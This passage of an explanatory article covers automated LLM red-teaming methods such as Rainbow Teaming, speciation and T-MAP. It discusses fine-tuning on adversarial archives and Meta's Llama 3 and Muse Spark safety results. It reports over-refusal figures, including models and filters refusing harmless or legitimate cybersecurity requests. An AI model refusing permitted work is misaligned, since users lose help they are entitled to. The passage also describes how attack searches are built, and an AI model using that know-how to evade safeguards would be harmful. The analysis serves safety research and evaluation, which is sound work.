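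The evidence so far is thin. After 30 generations of 30 recipes, the search had filled 36 of 216 cells. Every recipe carried the same vague placeholder request, so lengths probably varied little and many cells may have been impossible to fill. The judge looked for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and up to 1 for compliance, so a "successful" response need not have contained anything harmful. Mitra read 50 responses and found that about 12% had the wrong score. The best recipe scored 0.8 on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No recipe scored above 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and because every recipe did equally well, the search had no basis for choosing among them. Mitra does not claim that a bigger search would fail too.

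Both methods still need people to choose the categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, drop the grid and group prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. They measured similarity in two ways, by comparing numerical representations of meaning and by using a model to predict whether each prompt implies the other. They tried each measure with two rules for forming groups and ran every combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and responded to them, and OpenAI's moderation model scored the responses.

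The median score of the 50 best prompts was between 0.63 and 0.80 with species and 0.60 without. The results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not reliably rank the grouping rules. The best prompts became less varied over time in every version, and having more species did not consistently help. One of the two versions that reached 0.80 typically ended with only two species, because its similarity measure had linked prompts on unrelated topics through chains of intermediate ones. Its highest-scoring prompts were largely variations on a few seeds. The other version kept 55 species, and its best prompts covered many topics. Removing the grid therefore moves the human choice from a list of categories, which a reader can inspect, to a similarity measure, whose effects are harder to predict.

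### Why a full grid does not mean that every attack was found

*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to AI agents that use software tools. Its method filled the largest share of cells of those it compared, but the paper cautions that this share is not a definitive measure of diversity. It therefore also counts how many different sequences of tool use the attacks trigger.

The problem is worse for safety claims. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument, but its reasoning about grids also applies to prompts. Suppose a developer finds and completely repairs the weaknesses in 99 of 100 cells. The average severity across the grid must now be low, but the worst weakness could still be in the last cell.

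They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of every weakness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst severity among the uncovered cells was 0.95 when the search had covered 55% of the grid, and it was the same at 82%. It was still 0.62 at 96%, and 0.15 when only one cell was left.

The simulation optimistically assumes that covering a cell deals with every prompt in it, but a real cell contains an enormous number of possible prompts. The archived prompt shows that the cell's worst weakness is at least as bad as the one it exploits. The same cell may contain a much worse one, and training the model to refuse the archived prompt may leave other prompts working. The archive also has no cells for kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

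Shihab and Afrin show what a guarantee would require. Let *r* be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested example, and let *L* be the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If no tested example has a severity above *ε* after the repair, no attack can have a severity above *ε* + *Lr*. For prompts, both *L* and *r* would be hard to bound. Changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer, which makes *L* large, and a list of risk categories and attack styles doesn't measure how far away the nearest untested attack might be.

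## Training models on the prompts, and the use in Llama 3

Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from the archives generated against it, then measured how many attacks still worked. They did not try to prove a guarantee of robustness.

The researchers first ran the search 15 times against the model, which produced 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total. They used twelve archives (1,200 prompts) for training and the other three (300 prompts) for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B, given a handwritten system prompt, wrote a refusal for each training prompt. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on prompts paired with the desired responses.

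Rainbow Teaming describes this as a low-cost alternative to having people write the data. Getting 1,500 prompts still took 15 runs of 14,000 batched calls each, or 210,000 calls in total. The paper suggests that developers could also save prompts from earlier stages of each search, which might make the dataset about ten times larger without any extra calls. Those prompts would mostly be weaker, since the search later replaced them.

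| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of the 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR of the 300 held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR on JailbreakBench, judged by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| ASR of a new Rainbow Teaming search, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
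| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The first two rows are close to a perfect result. Out of 300 held-out prompts, 0.3% is one prompt and 0.7% is two.

The PAIR result suggests that the training also helped against a different method, but the numbers are small. The 14% seems to be PAIR's 14 successful prompts divided by the 100 behaviours. Those 14 would be 0.7% of its 2,000 prompts. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers ran PAIR again on the trained model or only sent the old prompts again, which would be an easier test to pass.

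### Why the second search matters more

The held-out prompts were also an easy test because they closely resembled the training prompts. Both sets came from the same search, with the same mutator, grid and target. For every held-out prompt, the training data contained 12 prompts written for the same cell.

The search had also selected the held-out prompts because they worked against the untrained model. Training changes the model, so these prompts may fail afterwards even if the model has other weaknesses, which a real attacker would look for.

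Samvelyan and colleagues therefore reran the search against the trained model. The model had refused nearly all the old attacks, but once the search could adapt to it, 39% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded.

A fall from 92% to 39% is a large improvement, but the safety system prompt alone lowered the untrained model's ASR to 51%. Training on 1,200 examples therefore lowered ASR only 12 points further than a few sentences of instruction did. The 39% is also better read as a minimum, because it comes from one kind of search with a fixed budget, using the same risk categories and attack styles as the training data. Unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

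Samvelyan and colleagues expected that repeating the cycle of searching and training would make the model even more robust. On their project page, they present this as a path to automated improvement, but they report only one round, which cannot show whether the ASR would keep falling or level off.

### Side effects, and a missing measurement

The training barely affected the model's general abilities. Its scores on GSM8K and MMLU each fell by less than one percentage point, and the paper gives no margins of error, so these drops may be noise.

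The safety and helpfulness scores come from reward models that Meta built to rate responses when it trained Llama 2. The safety score rose slightly, even though Llama 2's original training had already used the dataset behind that test. The helpfulness score fell slightly. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the fall to training only on adversarial prompts. They expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would cancel it, but left that to future work.

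*Rainbow Teaming* does not report how often the trained model refused harmless requests. This is a serious gap because every desired response in the training data was a refusal. For a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*, supervised fine-tuning minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y*. The loss fell as the model became more likely to refuse the training prompts, and it did not rise if the model also started refusing harmless ones.

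The attack styles increase the risk that a model learns to refuse harmless prompts, since many of the styles are ordinary ways of writing. People use slang, misspell words and ask about historical events without any harmful purpose. A model could learn to refuse a slang-filled request because it asks for help with fraud, but it could also learn to refuse prompts because they contain slang or mention fraud at all, including a question about how to spot a scam. All of these would lower the ASR, both on the held-out prompts and in the second search, and a model that refused everything would score 0% on both.

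The model did not refuse everything, or it would have failed GSM8K and MMLU, and its helpfulness score would presumably have fallen much further. But maths problems seldom look like attacks, so they would not show whether the model had become too cautious only about sensitive subjects. A better test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

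The researchers knew about this risk because the safety system prompt had made the model over-cautious. Safety training can have the same effect. In the Polish study, safety-trained PLLuM models refused 5–10% of harmless prompts.

### How Meta used the method in Llama 3

Meta's Llama team measured false refusals when it trained its own models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), the team names Rainbow Teaming as one source of its safety training data.

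Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 in July, in the same two sizes and a 405-billion-parameter version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results only for Llama 3.1, which it calls "Llama 3" for brevity. Samvelyan and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter model from April, so their 92% ASR is not evidence of whether the safety training described in July worked. The *RainbowPlus* re-run did attack Llama 3.1 8B, but it had no version trained without the Rainbow Teaming data for comparison.

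Most of the safety data came from people working for Meta's data vendors. The Llama team found that this data could contain errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety policies were subtle, so it built AI tools to help check the annotations. It also added synthetic data to improve quality and coverage. To generate more adversarial examples, the team prompted models with examples and carefully written instructions, altered existing prompts to reflect new kinds of attack, and used "advanced algorithms including Rainbow Teaming". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no further detail about how the team used Rainbow Teaming in the safety training.

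The safety data were mainly human-written. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a blog post from the same day, Meta reports that it produced most of its supervised fine-tuning examples synthetically, but this includes fine-tuning for all the models' abilities. The post also credits "human and AI-enabled red teaming" with improving the fine-tuning data, without naming Rainbow Teaming.

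Meta evidently thought Rainbow Teaming useful enough to adopt, but these documents don't show whether it made Llama 3.1 safer, or by how much. The Llama team does not say how many prompts came from the method, or describe the grid, the target or the responses it paired with the prompts. Most importantly, it reports no comparison between a model trained with these prompts and one trained without them. The team concluded from experiments on its safety data that quality mattered more than quantity, but it does not break the results down by source.

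The team's human red teamers found that role play and hypothetical scenarios, both styles in the Rainbow Teaming grid, worked against many successive versions of the model during development. Training on such prompts may not have fixed the weakness, or those versions may have come before the training. The red teamers also found that multi-turn conversations generally drew more harmful responses than single messages. Rainbow Teaming's archives contain only single messages, so training on them might do little against such conversations.

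### Balancing violations against false refusals

The Llama team used adversarial prompts to measure the violation rate, which is how often the model's responses break a safety policy. It used borderline prompts to measure the false refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses a request that it could have answered safely. Borderline prompts resemble adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer. One example in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

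The violation rate is not directly comparable with Rainbow Teaming's ASR, because the team measured it on fixed sets of human-written prompts, while Rainbow Teaming keeps changing its prompts until they work on a particular model. As the Llama 2 experiment showed, a model can do very well on a fixed set and still be vulnerable to a new search.

The team also added borderline prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. This penalised the model for refusing everything suspicious, which the Llama 2 experiment had not done. The team used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. It also included adversarial and borderline prompts in a later stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt.

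The 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe, and the team found it harder to keep both rates low in smaller models. Larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If the same holds for Llama 2, Samvelyan and colleagues did their refusal-only training on a model whose size made it especially likely to become over-cautious.

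The team also found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so it collected data for each language and added adversarial and borderline examples in stages while monitoring both rates. An archive of English prompts would therefore be of limited use for other languages.

The clearest figures on the trade-off come from adding Llama Guard 3 as a filter to the 405-billion-parameter model. The table shows the relative changes for English.

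| Where Llama Guard 3 filters | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompts | −76% | +95% |
| The model's responses | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Suppose the model without a filter broke a policy on 10% of adversarial prompts and wrongly refused 4% of borderline ones (both starting rates are invented). Filtering only the responses would cut violations to 2.5% and raise false refusals to 5%. Filtering only the prompts would cut violations by about as much, to 2.4%, but would raise false refusals to 7.8%.

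The Llama team concludes that its models strike a good balance between safety and false refusals. With Llama Guard, the largest model was at least as safe as two competing systems in every supported language, and its false refusal rate was competitive. Without Llama Guard, it had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. These comparisons used Meta's internal benchmarks, each with more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability. The team acknowledges in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that outsiders cannot reproduce the results, so it does not name the competitors.

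### Later Meta models

In April 2026, Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, a long report on a newer model. It cites GOAT, another automated red-teaming method, but not Rainbow Teaming. Meta may have stopped using Rainbow Teaming, or it may have used it without citing it.

The tests in the report start from 202 specific harmful behaviours and try increasingly elaborate attacks on each until one works. In the last stage, a language model converses with the target for up to five turns and learns from its failed attempts. This is closer to PAIR than to a search for variety. The full sequence of attacks succeeded on 44.6% of the behaviours.

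Meta also warns that training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it over-cautious, and this time it measured false refusals partly on a public benchmark, OR-Bench. Muse Spark refused 8.0% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and 11.0% of an internal set of legitimate cybersecurity questions. The Meta AI assistant, which adds further safeguards to the same model, refused 17.6% of those cybersecurity questions in its slower reasoning mode and 30.3% in its faster mode.
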